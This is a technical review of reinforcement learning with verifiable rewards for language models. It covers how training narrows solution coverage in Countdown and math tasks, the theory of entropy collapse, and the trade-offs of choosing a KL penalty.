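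*ProRL*, by Liu and colleagues (2025), is the main evidence for longer training. According to *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), *ProRL* argues that prolonged reinforcement learning keeps the trained model ahead. Duration can't be the whole explanation, since the runs by Yue's and Yuan's groups lost more the longer they continued. Wen and colleagues report that Liu's group also suspected that earlier experiments used too narrow a range of training tasks.

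Part of the dispute is about what counts as new. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) holds that without outside exploration, RLVR can only exploit, preserve or collapse what the base model already contains. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that sharpening existing skills is enough to solve problems that were previously out of reach, because errors compound over a chain of steps. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each right half the time. It succeeds about once in a million tries, and pass@256 is about 0.02%. If practice on easier problems raises the model's accuracy on each step to 80%, pass@256 rises to about 95%.

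Both descriptions fit that example. The base model has full support, so it already "contained" the solution, but with a probability so low that no one would ever have sampled it. Whether training went beyond the base model depends on how many samples the base model is allowed.

Pass@1 can also rise without lowering pass@k. If training raises the success rate on every problem, pass@k rises at every k. The pass@k curves from before and after training can cross only if the model's success rate has fallen on some problems, so comparing success rates problem by problem is more useful than comparing the two averages.

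### Counting every solution in Countdown

*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026) uses a task where coverage can be measured exactly. A Countdown puzzle gives three or four numbers and a target, and the model must reach the target using each number once. For instance, 4, 5, 7 and 9 can make 24 as 4 × 7 − (9 − 5) or as 4 × 9 − (5 + 7). A solver lists every valid expression, counting rearrangements such as 4 × 7 and 7 × 4 as the same.

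They trained Qwen2.5-3B using PPO without a KL penalty and tested it on 150 new puzzles, drawing 320 samples per puzzle. They also tested public checkpoints from someone else's GRPO run on 135 puzzles that could not have been in its training data.

| Checkpoint | pass@1 | pass@256 | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO: base model | 0.001 | 0.228 | 0.097 |
| PPO: step 25 | 0.005 | 0.416 | 0.189 |
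| PPO: step 50 | 0.051 | 0.596 | 0.337 |
| PPO: step 75 | 0.129 | 0.543 | 0.283 |
| PPO: step 150 | 0.323 | 0.457 | 0.152 |
| PPO: step 275 | 0.285 | 0.385 | 0.111 |
| GRPO: step 25 | 0.121 | 0.750 | 0.467 |
| GRPO: step 450 | 0.429 | 0.621 | 0.268 |

Between steps 50 and 275, PPO raised pass@1 by a factor of 5.6 and cut coverage by two thirds. The paper's text gives a more than fiftyfold rise in accuracy over that interval, but its table shows a rise that large only when measured from step 25. After step 150, accuracy and coverage both declined.

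Coverage more than tripled at first, from 0.097 to 0.337. The base model put fewer than 3% of its outputs in a valid format, so much of that gain probably came from learning the format. The final model still beats the base model on all three measures, so the loss shows up only in a comparison with step 50. Anyone who kept just the first and last checkpoints of a run like this would miss it.

On the 58 puzzles that the model solved at both step 50 and step 275, coverage fell by about half, from 0.564 to 0.286, while pass@64 rose slightly, from 0.960 to 0.971. Pass@k therefore did not reflect the loss of coverage.

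Another 33 puzzles went from solved to unsolved, and 2,048 more samples on each solved none of them. This result is less certain because Zhou and Li cut test responses at 256 tokens, although training had allowed 1,024, and the final model never produced a readable answer on these puzzles. It may have been running longer searches that the limit cut off. But the GRPO evaluation allowed 1,024 tokens and still showed a large loss of coverage.

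### Access and execution

A solution can disappear because the model never starts it or because it starts and then goes wrong. Zhou and Li group solutions by their opening, meaning the first number and operator, such as "4 ×". For each opening b,

P(solve through b) = P(open with b) × P(finish correctly | b)

They call the first factor access and the second execution.

To locate the change, they computed the log-probability of each token in 1,530 solver-written solutions at steps 25 and 275 of the PPO run. Between those steps, it fell by 4.50 nats per token before the first operator and by 0.28 nats per token after it, a ratio of 16. In the GRPO run, the falls were 8.08 and 0.71 nats per token, a ratio of 11.

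Per-token ratios exaggerate the contrast because the opening is only about two tokens long. In total, the opening of a PPO solution lost 8.5 nats of entropy and the rest lost 3.1, so the opening still accounts for nearly three quarters of the fall.

They then gave the final PPO model an opening such as "Let me try: 4 *" and let it write the rest. The rate of valid solutions with the chosen opening rose from 0.018 to 0.212. Picking the remaining arithmetic at random would succeed about 0.070 of the time, so the model did much better than chance.

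That jump alone doesn't show that training had closed off access to solutions, because the step-50 model improved by a similar factor, from 0.009 to 0.113. Following the same openings through training gives stronger evidence. Between steps 50 and 275, the model's own choices became more concentrated, while its success rate from a matched set of supplied openings rose by 0.107. When given 28 openings that it had used at step 50 but never in 320 samples at step 275, the model had a success rate of 0.529 at step 275, up from 0.475 at step 50.

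Some solutions are harder to recover, and the success rate across a wider set of 276 unused openings was only 0.087. Supplying an opening also lowered the late GRPO model's chance of giving any valid answer from 0.434 to 0.354, presumably by steering the model away from its most reliable approach.

RL also narrows how solutions begin on ordinary mathematics problems, where the first complete calculation is used as a proxy for the opening. In Qwen2.5-14B, RL lowered the entropy of that calculation by 41%, while pass@64 stayed at 0.774. On one GSM8K problem about cookies, the 7B base model worked backwards from the final count in 10 of its 59 correct responses. The trained model never did so in 64 tries, though it solved the problem easily. However, longer solutions leave more room for later errors, and in Countdown the late model's advantage in execution shrank as more steps remained.

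### Recovering lost solutions without retraining

If the model can still finish the solutions it no longer starts, a change to how it starts should bring some back. Zhou and Li tested several changes to the final PPO model on 100 puzzles, with 64 samples each:

| Method | pass@1 | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.278 | 0.111 |
| Asking for a different method | 0.282 | 0.125 |
| Raising temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 | 0.264 | 0.127 |
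| Blending layers 20–28 with step 50 | 0.305 | 0.152 |
| Half the samples from step 50 | 0.161 | 0.211 |

Layer blending replaces the parameters of the chosen layers with the average of their values at steps 50 and 275. It raised coverage by 37% with no loss of accuracy. The apparent gain in pass@1 is within the margin of error. Splitting the samples between the two checkpoints recovered far more solutions but greatly reduced accuracy per sample, so it suits settings where a verifier picks out the right answers.

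Both methods need the earlier checkpoint. An alternative that doesn't is to spread samples evenly over the valid openings, which raised coverage by 0.077 compared with ordinary sampling under the same token budget. A solver supplied those openings, so the method is limited to tasks that have one. The method gave no benefit at step 50, when the model was still choosing varied openings by itself.

### Supervised and staged training

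Zhou and Li also fine-tuned the GRPO run's starting model on solutions from the solver. Coverage was 0.471 with one solution per training puzzle, 0.709 with up to four, and 0.766 with up to eight, compared with 0.268 for the late GRPO model. With up to four solutions per puzzle, pass@256 was 0.916, compared with 0.621 for the late GRPO model.

The results show that a 3B model can solve Countdown and keep many solutions, but they are not a fair comparison of training methods. The supervised model was trained on a varied set of answers from a solver, which an RL policy would have had to find for itself. Accuracy also differed, at 0.333 for the four-solution model and 0.429 for GRPO.

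Starting RL from the varied model did not keep entropy high. After 500 steps of GRPO from the four-solution checkpoint, entropy averaged 0.085 nats over the last 100 updates. Zhou and Li treat this as the return of the same narrowing, but they do not report coverage for the run, so it is unclear how many solutions the model lost.

Olmo 3, whose developers applied SFT, DPO and RLVR in turn, kept more variety:

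| 7B model | pass@1 | pass@64 | Entropy of first calculation (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 base | 0.379 | 0.754 | 1.063 |
| Qwen2.5 after RLVR | 0.510 | 0.760 | 0.744 |
| Olmo 3 after SFT | 0.447 | 0.781 | 1.189 |
| Olmo 3 after DPO | 0.508 | 0.784 | 1.269 |
| Olmo 3 after RLVR | 0.613 | 0.828 | 1.137 |

RLVR clearly extended what Olmo 3 solves in 64 tries, raising pass@64 by 4.4 points, and lowered the entropy of the first calculation by only a tenth. This doesn't show that the order of the stages was responsible, because the two families also differ in data and training recipe. The Olmo figures begin after SFT, when Olmo 3 had already lost much of its diversity, according to Karouzos and colleagues.

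### Positive probability and practical absence

These results are consistent with full support, since every opening keeps a positive probability. The experiments that supplied the opening show that a solution can be likely once it has begun. If the policy starts a solution once in 10,000 responses and then finishes it half the time, the solution appears once in 20,000. Between steps 25 and 275, the probabilities of the 1,530 solver-written solutions typically fell by a factor of about 100,000. However, each of these solutions is a single exact wording, and the model could express the same arithmetic in others.

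Sampling alone can't show whether an opening is impossible or just very rare. Zhou and Li drew 1,024 responses per puzzle from the final model and split them in half. Of the 337 openings missing from the first half, 336 were also missing from the second. If an opening is missing from the 512 responses in the second half, its probability is below about 0.6% with 95% confidence. But an opening used once in 1,000 responses would still have a 60% chance of being missing from 512.

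The main Countdown tests also used top-p sampling at 0.9, which can set a small probability to zero. Turning it off at the same temperature raised the final model's coverage from 0.108 to 0.138, with pass@1 almost unchanged. Sampling without top-p and computing the policy's probabilities for known solutions would help check whether training has removed a solution.

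## Finding out why entropy falls

Two mechanisms can lower a policy's entropy during training. Updates may favour tokens that are already likely, which lowers entropy on average. Random sampling may also favour one of several equally good answers, and without a KL penalty nothing restores the balance. Drawing more samples per prompt reduces the effect of random sampling but doesn't change the average fall in entropy caused by the first mechanism.

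### The entropy change from one update

Suppose a policy chooses among several options, each with its own logit, and an update changes the logit of option a by δ(a). To first order, the option's probability changes by π(a) times the difference between δ(a) and the average change under π. Substituting this into the definition of entropy gives

ΔH ≈ −Cov(log π, δ)

where the covariance is an average over options drawn from π. It is positive when the logits of likely options rise more than those of unlikely ones, so entropy falls.

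The learning algorithm determines δ. Natural policy gradient measures the size of a step by how much the policy's distribution changes, not by how much its parameters change. With a separate logit for every option, it changes each logit by ηA(a), where η is the learning rate and A the advantage. The entropy change is then

ΔH ≈ −η Cov(log π, A)

Cui and colleagues report this theorem, crediting the derivation to Liu (2025).

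Take two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. If the common one is right, the average reward is 0.8, so the advantages are +0.2 and −0.8. Because the average advantage is zero, the covariance is

0.8 × 0.2 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × (−0.8) × log 0.2 = 0.16 × log 4 = 0.22

so entropy falls by about 0.22η. With η = 0.1, an exact calculation takes it from 0.500 to 0.478 nats, which matches the approximation.

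If the rare token is right, the advantages are −0.2 for the common token and +0.8 for the rare one, and entropy rises by 0.22η. Entropy peaks at 0.69 nats when the two tokens are equally likely, then falls towards zero as the probability of the right token approaches 1.

Natural policy gradient takes too much compute for routine use on language models. Ordinary policy gradient changes each logit by ηπ(a)A(a) instead, so the logits of likely options move further than those of unlikely options with the same advantage. The covariance becomes Cov(log π, πA), and entropy in the example falls by 0.07η instead of 0.22η.

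Rewards of 0 and 1 make the natural-gradient formula easier to interpret. If the policy solves a prompt with probability p, then

Cov(log π, A) = p(1 − p) × (average log π of right responses − average log π of wrong ones)

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which makes the first factor √(p(1 − p)). Entropy therefore falls on a prompt if right responses are, on average, more probable than wrong ones. Jin and colleagues found this pattern in Qwen2.5-Math-7B before training, measuring probability by the average log-probability per token. GRPO then raised the probability of both kinds of response and narrowed the gap between them, so by this formula the downward pressure on entropy should weaken as training proceeds.

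### Evidence for the covariance theorem

To test the theorem, Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B using GRPO with one update per batch. They treated each whole response as a single option, computed the covariance within each prompt's group of responses, and averaged over prompts. The covariance was large while entropy fell fast, then settled at a lower value. It stayed positive throughout, which is consistent with the steady decline in entropy.

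This is weaker support than they claim. The test used the ordinary-gradient formula, whereas the methods they built on the theorem use the natural-gradient one. It also compared a covariance between whole responses with an entropy averaged over tokens. A similar shape doesn't establish that one quantity determines the other, and neither does their fitted curve of accuracy against entropy.

Prompts that the model solved more often had higher covariance. In the formula for 0/1 rewards, the factor p(1 − p) is the same at pass rates of 20% and 80%, so most of the difference would have to come from a larger gap in log-probability between right and wrong responses. The finding fits Yuan and colleagues' result that further updates on frequently solved problems lower pass@256.

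Cui and colleagues also scored each token by multiplying how far its log-probability and its advantage deviated from their batch averages. At the first training step, the mean score over all tokens was 0.003, while the top 0.02% averaged 5.65. They conclude that a few outlier tokens play a dominant part in triggering entropy collapse.

By their figures, the top 0.02% of tokens contribute nearly 40% of the net total but only about 1.5% of the top half's total. The top half averages 0.152, so the bottom half must average about −0.146. The outliers make up a large share of the net total because the two halves nearly cancel.

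The outliers are also unlikely to be common tokens from right answers. A log-probability can't exceed zero, so a common token's log-probability can exceed the batch average by at most the average surprise per token, which roughly equals the mean token entropy. With 8 responses per group, an advantage can't exceed about 2.65. For a common token to score 5.65, the average surprise would have to be at least 2.1 nats, but Jin and colleagues measured an entropy of only 0.37 nats in a related model before training. The highest scores must therefore come mostly from rare tokens in failed responses, which the update makes even rarer.

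### Weak correlations from step to step

Jin and colleagues measured both versions of the covariance in five runs of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The runs included GRPO with one and with four updates per batch, and training only on tokens with positive advantages or only on those with negative advantages. The researchers calculated the rank correlation between each covariance and the fall in entropy at the same step. The correlations were generally small even with one update per batch, so stale data can't be the main reason they were small.

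Jin and colleagues hypothesise that this happens because the theory assumes plain gradient descent, while the runs used AdamW. AdamW scales each parameter's step according to the size of its recent gradients, so changes in logits are no longer proportional to the advantage. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by repeating a run with plain gradient descent.

Noisy measurement could also weaken the correlation. If each batch contains different prompts, measured entropy changes from step to step even when the policy doesn't. Measuring entropy on the same prompts immediately before and after an update would remove this noise. The similar curves in Cui and colleagues' experiment are compatible with weak step-by-step correlations, because a formula can describe a trend over hundreds of steps but predict individual steps poorly.

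*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers another explanation, arguing that Cui and colleagues' estimate assumes that all queries in a batch have the same entropy, which is rarely true. A log-probability of −1 is low where the model is nearly certain, but ordinary where it is choosing among three equally likely words. Comparing log-probabilities with the batch average ignores this difference.

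Their own estimate uses the entropy at each position. During ordinary GRPO training, they compared both estimates with the actual change in entropy:

| Model | Rank correlation, Cui and colleagues' covariance | Rank correlation, Hao and colleagues' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Math-1.5B | 0.04 | 0.65 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| Math-7B | 0.06 | 0.61 |

The new estimate also assumes a plain gradient step with separate logits. If these runs used an adaptive optimiser, as is usual, the optimiser can't be the main reason for the low correlations, and pooling tokens from different positions is a better explanation. Hao and colleagues overstate the accuracy of their approximation when they call it tight, because its Pearson correlation with the true change was 0.39 to 0.42, so a straight-line fit would explain only 15–18% of the variance.

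### Which tokens raise and lower entropy

*On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* derives the effect of an update on one token. If an update raises the logit of a token with probability p by a small amount ε and leaves the other logits alone, then

ΔH ≈ −ε p (H + log p)

Raising the logit therefore lowers entropy if p is above e^(−H) and raises entropy if p is below it. This threshold is one divided by the branching factor. At the position with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, H is 0.50 nats and the threshold is 0.61. Penalising a token lowers its logit, so it has the opposite effect on entropy.

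An actual GRPO update also moves the logits of tokens that were not sampled. When the advantage is positive, it raises the sampled token's logit and lowers each other logit in proportion to that token's probability. If S is the value of p(H + log p) for each token, the full result is

ΔH ≈ −ηA (S of the sampled token − average S under the policy)

when the policy has not changed since sampling. The average makes a difference for tokens near the threshold. With probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, the threshold is 0.425, so the simpler rule predicts that rewarding the 0.45 token lowers entropy. The full formula gives a small rise, because the update also takes probability away from the 0.50 token.

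In the two-token example, S is 0.22 for the common token and −0.22 for the rare one, with an average of 0.13. If the common token is right, entropy falls by 0.018η each time the policy samples it and by 0.284η each time the policy samples the rare, wrong token. Weighting these falls by how often each token is sampled gives the total of 0.07η found earlier, and 80% of it comes from penalising the rare token.

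The formula also helps explain why the covariance score predicts poorly. At this position, penalising a token with probability 0.2 lowers entropy by 0.35 per unit of |ηA|, while penalising an additional token with probability close to zero lowers it by only 0.13. The covariance score instead keeps growing as the token gets rarer, so it overstates the immediate effect of the rarest tokens.

If a token's advantage doesn't depend on which token the policy sampled, the average effect on entropy is zero. Entropy falls only if likely tokens tend to have higher advantages. *On the Entropy Dynamics* measured the relevant covariance across training batches and found that it pushed entropy down more strongly than up. The paper's interpretation is that models usually get right answers from "safe", high-probability responses, while exploratory responses fail more often.

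The paper's strongest evidence comes from experiments that restricted which tokens were used in training. Entropy fell when training used only rewarded tokens that the simpler rule identifies as entropy-lowering (S above zero), and rose when it used only rewarded tokens with S below zero. For penalised tokens, both results reversed. This shows that the rule usually predicts the direction of entropy change correctly in a real network, even though its derivation treats every logit as independent. According to the paper, a rigorous treatment of shared parameters remains an open problem.

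Hao and colleagues describe the same directions using four cases:

| | Response succeeds | Response fails |
|---|---|---|
| Likely token | Becomes more likely, entropy falls | Becomes less likely, entropy rises |
| Unlikely token | Becomes more likely, entropy rises | Becomes even less likely, entropy falls |

The formula combines a token's probability, the entropy at its position, the advantage, and whether clipping has blocked the update. High-entropy positions tend to change most because they have more entropy to gain or lose.

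Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, added up the estimated entropy changes from all tokens at each step. In GRPO runs of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the total was strongly negative for the first 50 steps and then approached zero. Entropy started at about 0.25 nats, fell sharply over the same 50 steps and was soon close to zero. The curves were very similar with one update per batch and with eight.

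The finding that entropy-decreasing tokens outweigh entropy-increasing ones nearly restates the fall in entropy, since the contributions in any accurate breakdown of a fall must add up to a negative number. The comparison between one and eight updates is more informative, because it confirms that collapse needs neither clipping nor stale data. However, Xu and colleagues used a learning rate of 2.83 × 10⁻⁶ for one update per batch and 1 × 10⁻⁶ for eight, so the similarity of the curves doesn't show that the number of updates has no effect.

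The published formulas also differ. With no stale data, Hao and colleagues weight each token by 1 − π, while Xu and colleagues use (1 − π)². For a token with a probability of 0.9, the second weight is ten times smaller. Both formulas give the same sign for a single token's effect on entropy, but they can give different signs for the total over a batch. Anyone using such an estimate should check it against measured entropy first.

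### Right responses, wrong responses and the source of the collapse

Jin and colleagues conclude that tokens with positive advantages are the main cause of entropy collapse. Entropy ended at 0.015 nats when they trained only on tokens with non-negative advantages, compared with 0.88 nats when they trained only on tokens with non-positive advantages. Hao and colleagues saw the same contrast between training on correct responses and training on incorrect ones. The result is well supported as an observation about GRPO in practice.

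Jin and colleagues explain the fall in entropy by noting that the policy samples likely tokens more often, so positive advantages keep reinforcing them. This argument is incomplete, because rewarding every sampled token equally has no effect on average. Less frequent tokens get a larger increase in their logits when the policy samples them, which exactly offsets their being sampled less often.

For 0/1 rewards, the average gradient from right responses alone points in the same direction as the average gradient from wrong responses alone, because making right responses more probable in total makes wrong ones less probable in total. However, training on right responses gives more weight to prompts the model seldom solves, while training on wrong responses gives more weight to prompts it usually solves. If easy prompts have higher covariance, as Cui and colleagues found, the run on wrong responses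 should have lost more entropy, but it lost less.

The contrast must therefore come from something the simple theory leaves out. Jin and colleagues made four updates per batch with clipping, which acts differently on rewarded and penalised tokens. Shared parameters and the optimiser could also contribute. Repeating the two runs with one update per batch would show how much of the contrast clipping causes.

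### Equally good answers under exact updates

The covariance theorem explains how a policy shifts probability from wrong answers to right ones, but not, by itself, why it shifts probability from one right answer to another. Two right answers have the same advantage, so under natural policy gradient their logits rise equally and the odds between them never change.

Ordinary policy gradient multiplies each answer's advantage by its probability. As long as the policy still makes mistakes, right answers have a positive advantage, so common right answers gain more than rare ones. This happens even if the gradient is exact, without sampling noise.

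The effect is large in the earlier four-answer example, where the reference model gives the common right answer a probability of 0.27 and the rare one 0.03. Following the exact gradients without a KL penalty, in very small steps, gives these odds between the two right answers:

| Accuracy | Natural policy gradient | Ordinary policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (start) | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | about 63 to 1 |
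| 99% | 9 to 1 | about 310 to 1 |

GRPO's standardisation rescales all the logit changes for a prompt by the same factor, so it changes how fast the policy moves but not the path it takes. With endless training, the odds between the two answers under ordinary policy gradient grow without limit. The two answers have equal value under the objective with β = 0, so this preference comes entirely from the update rule. It is an example of the first cause of entropy loss, updates that favour what is already likely.

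*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* bases its case against the expected-return term on idealised dynamics in which the log-odds between two outcomes change at a constant rate equal to the difference in their rewards:

d/dt log(π(a)/π(b)) = R(a) − R(b)

Here t is the accumulated learning rate. With a reward gap of 0.1, two outcomes that start equally likely reach odds of 100 to 1 by t = 46, and the odds keep growing exponentially. This explains collapse well when rewards differ, even if the difference is only noise in a reward model.

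When rewards are equal, however, the right-hand side is zero and the odds keep their initial value, so the linear result can't explain the loss of equally correct answers. Multiplying by the answer's probability can explain that loss, and the paper's remedy, inverse probability scaling, is meant to counteract this multiplication.

### Random drift between equally good answers

Even if two right answers start with equal probability, sampling can eliminate one. In a paper on diversity collapse in reasoning models, Dang and colleagues (2025) prove that training with REINFORCE or GRPO without a KL term leaves the model giving a single answer, even when several are equally correct. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, samples a response and moves the parameters in the direction that makes that response more probable, with a step proportional to its reward.

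Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, a and b. Both are correct, and each has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 0.5. REINFORCE draws one sample per update, with a learning rate of 0.2 and no baseline. If the first sample is answer a, its logit rises by 0.1 and b's falls by 0.1, so a's probability rises to 0.55.

On the next update, the policy samples a with probability 0.55, which raises the log-odds of a by 0.18, or b with probability 0.45, which lowers them by 0.22. The average change is zero, so the log-odds follow a random walk, with no tendency to move further towards a or back to an even split.

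The walk's steps get smaller as one answer becomes dominant. When a has a probability of 0.99, sampling it again barely changes the policy, and b appears only about once in 100 samples. The policy can still move back, but it spends more and more of its time close to a single answer. If the walk is treated as continuous, it takes an average of about 150 updates to reach odds of 9 to 1 in favour of either answer, and about 1,500 to reach 99 to 1. Halving the learning rate quadruples these times.

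Subtracting the average reward stops the drift. Both answers earn 1, so the average is 1, every advantage is zero, and the policy doesn't change. The same happens in GRPO whenever every response in a group is right, so drift under GRPO depends on the policy still giving some wrong answers.

Suppose a group of four responses contains the right answer a twice, the right answer b once and a wrong answer once. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right response has an advantage of 0.58 and the wrong one has an advantage of −1.73. Averaged over the group, the update raises a's logit by 0.29η and b's by 0.14η. It favours a only because a appeared twice. If a and b are equally likely, the next mixed group is just as likely to favour b, but once a is more likely than b, mixed groups favour a on average.

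Wrong answers never disappear completely, so mixed groups keep appearing, though more and more rarely. In this simple setting, the error rate eventually falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of updates, so each tenfold increase in updates adds about the same number of mixed groups. The policy still converges to one answer, but on a prompt the model almost always solves, GRPO moves it there extremely slowly late in training.

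The theorem also doesn't account for the fact that prompts share parameters. A run on thousands of prompts samples each one only occasionally, so drift on any single prompt may be slow. If a random preference, such as starting every solution with algebra, generalises across prompts, updates on many prompts can reinforce it. These updates can also cancel one another, and the theorem doesn't show which will happen.

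*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) studies path-finding in a graph, where several routes can be equally valid. It finds that under policy gradient without a KL term, diversity keeps falling even after accuracy is perfect. This is consistent with REINFORCE with raw rewards, which keeps updating the model when every response succeeds. The result should not carry over directly to GRPO, because when all responses to a prompt are correct, each has zero advantage. If entropy on such prompts keeps falling in a GRPO run, updates on other prompts must be the cause.

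### What remains when β is above zero

A KL penalty adds a force towards the reference model. In the idealised dynamics with separate logits, the log-odds L between two answers follow

dL/dt = R(a) − R(b) − β(L − L_ref)

where L_ref is the log-odds under the reference model. Instead of growing for ever, L levels off at L_ref + (R(a) − R(b))/β, which is the KL-regularised optimum. Approaching it takes a time proportional to 1/β, so a short run with a small β can look almost the same as a run without a penalty.

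The theorems depend on different assumptions, and the penalty changes their predictions in different ways:

| Result | Main assumptions | Equally good answers at β = 0 | With β above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance theorem, natural gradient (Cui and colleagues) | Separate logits, small steps, exact advantages | Odds stay fixed | Reference odds remain, but removing wrong answers can still lower entropy |
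| Covariance theorem, ordinary gradient | The same, with plain gradient steps | The more common answer gains | Odds eventually return to the reference odds |
| Single-answer theorem (Dang and colleagues) | One prompt, a fixed set of answers, random samples, endless training | One answer takes over | Drift becomes a fluctuation around the reference odds |
| Linear log-odds (*Expected Return*) | Idealised dynamics without sampling noise | Odds stay fixed, and only unequal rewards separate answers | Log-odds level off |
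| Planning analysis (*Benefits and Pitfalls*) | Path-finding with policy gradient | Diversity keeps falling | The result does not apply |

The first cause is the one that most clearly still operates when β is positive. The penalty reduces the advantage of responses to which the policy already gives more probability than the reference model does, but when β is small, the optimum still gives wrong answers almost no probability, which removes the entropy they contributed.

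Permanent drift onto one of several equal answers does not survive in theory, but a small β may not prevent it in practice. In the two-answer example, the average pull on the log-odds from ordinary policy gradient is

2ηβ π(a)π(b) × (distance from the reference log-odds)

The pull weakens as either answer becomes rare, which is when it is most needed. With one sample per update and a learning rate of 0.2, β would have to be around 0.8 to keep typical fluctuations in the log-odds to about 0.5, or a factor of 1.6 in the odds. At β = 0.001, the pull is far too weak to stop the random walk from reaching very uneven odds.

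### Separating the causes in a real run

The most direct test is to repeat a run with different random seeds. If updates favour the more common answer, most runs should end on the answer the starting model was more likely to give. Drift can end on either answer, although it is more likely to end on that one too. In GX-Chen and colleagues' experiment with the numbers 1 and 2, the starting model was more likely to give 1, so either cause can explain the runs that settled on 1. Sampling noise must have contributed to any run that settled on 2, because exact updates never make the less likely of two equally good answers the more likely one.

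Changing the number of responses sampled per prompt separates the causes further. Doubling it halves the variance of the drift and barely changes the average update. If the same answer then survives across more seeds but entropy falls as fast as before, drift determined which answer survived and the average update caused the fall. The learning rate should stay the same, because raising it along with the number of samples would bring back some of the noise.

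To check the average push, one can log the gap between the log-probabilities of right and wrong responses, which training already computes. If right responses have much higher log-probabilities, entropy should fall. If entropy keeps falling after the gap has closed, differences among the right responses, drift or changes on other prompts become more likely explanations. The comparison should use responses of similar length, because each extra token lowers a response's log-probability and wrong responses may be longer.

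## Setting the KL penalty: coefficient, estimator and reference resets

A KL penalty should eventually return the odds between equally good answers to those of the reference model, but at the small coefficients most reasoning runs use, sampling noise can overwhelm it. The penalty also affects accuracy, forgetting and stability, so its weak effect on diversity isn't enough to decide whether to use one. Anyone who uses the penalty has to choose a coefficient, decide whether to ever update the reference model, and choose how to estimate the divergence from samples. The estimator gets the least attention, although a poor one can cancel the penalty or reverse its direction.

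### Whether to have a penalty at all

There is a strong case for a KL penalty in RLHF. A reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data, and as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, a policy that maximises only the learned reward may exploit the reward model's errors. The penalty also limits forgetting. Dymetman points out that without the penalty (β = 0), the objective doesn't include the starting model, so it does nothing to protect abilities that the reward doesn't test. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) compared coefficients of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 and found that larger ones partly reduced forgetting, although averaging model parameters worked much better.

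*DAPO* drops the KL penalty, arguing that reasoning models can move far from their starting point. If a policy writes 10,000-token responses and diverges from the reference model by 0.05 nats per token, the divergence over a whole response is 500 nats. At β = 0.001, the penalty is 0.5 units of reward, half the difference between a right and a wrong answer when rewards are 1 and 0. The minimum divergence needed to always answer correctly is log(1/p), where p is the reference model's probability of a correct answer. This is far lower than 500 nats, so most of the penalty would be for changes that accuracy doesn't require.

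A verifier is harder to exploit than a reward model, which weakens the main argument for a KL penalty in RLHF. But a verifier can still reward answers that are correct by luck, and it doesn't stop the model from losing other abilities.

Cui and colleagues added a penalty to their mathematics runs at several coefficients. Entropy stabilised, but accuracy fell. This matches the regularised optimum for a large coefficient, where some of the entropy comes from probability on wrong answers. In the earlier four-answer example, the optimum at β = 0.5 has almost three times the entropy of the optimum at β = 0.1, but is right only 76% of the time. A stable entropy curve alone therefore doesn't show that a penalty is preserving useful variety.

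Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, analyse the trade-off on path-finding in a graph. Suppose the model is at one node and has to choose the next. With a penalty of weight λ, they prove that at any stable point of policy gradient each option k either has zero probability or satisfies

q(k) ∝ q_base(k) exp(p(k)/λ)

where q_base is the starting model's probability and p(k) is the chance that the path will be valid if the model picks k. This is the familiar formula for the optimum, applied one step at a time. Wang and colleagues conclude that the penalty preserves diversity when the base model is capable but can hinder learning when it is weak, since a good option with a low starting probability can gain only so much.

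They tested this on a one-layer transformer and a random graph of 100 nodes. Without the penalty, the model eventually gave only one path for each training pair. With larger values of λ, it kept more distinct correct paths but was less accurate.

A weak base model limits the optimum much less when λ is small. If the base model gives the only valid option a probability of 1%, the formula gives that option 7% at λ = 0.5 and 99.6% at λ = 0.1. Most reasoning runs use smaller coefficients, so any loss of accuracy in them probably comes from the training process and not from the optimum.

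The theorem is less reassuring about diversity because it allows zero probabilities. Policy gradient never samples an option with zero probability, so nothing restores it, and the zero can persist at a stable point even with the KL penalty. A softmax never assigns exactly zero probability, but a small enough probability has the same effect.

Nvidia's *Scaling Up RL* (2025), which describes the same kind of prolonged training as *ProRL*, makes the main case for keeping a KL penalty with verifiable rewards. It argues that the reasons for dropping the penalty apply mostly to base models, whereas its own starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, could already write coherent reasoning. In the paper's comparison, entropy under GRPO without a penalty dropped sharply early on and stayed low. A penalty with β = 0.0001 reduced the collapse, as did clip-higher and an entropy bonus that switched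 on only when needed. The final recipe combined the penalty with clip-higher. The paper evaluates mathematics by pass@1, so it doesn't show whether the penalty preserved more of the solutions the model could find by repeated sampling.

A KL penalty isn't always worthwhile, even when the starting model is capable. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to predict the inputs and outputs of programs, and the run without a penalty did best. Their coefficient was 0.1, a thousand times Nvidia's, so this result doesn't contradict Nvidia's.

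The penalty helped more when the training data were stale. In asynchronous training, one set of machines generates responses while another updates the model, so the responses come from a policy several updates old. Shah and colleagues trained the same Qwen3 model on Countdown at asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20. Training became unstable without a penalty but stayed stable with two of the four versions they tested at β = 0.005.

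Some evidence for a KL penalty comes from experiments that used a different reference policy. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that when reward came only at the end of a sequence, GRPO collapsed at β = 0 and a coefficient of 0.04 stabilised it. Those models were trained from scratch, and the penalty measured distance from the policy that had just generated the batch, so it limited the size of each update but did not keep the policy near its starting point. KL-Cov, which the next section covers, also measures distance from the sampling policy.

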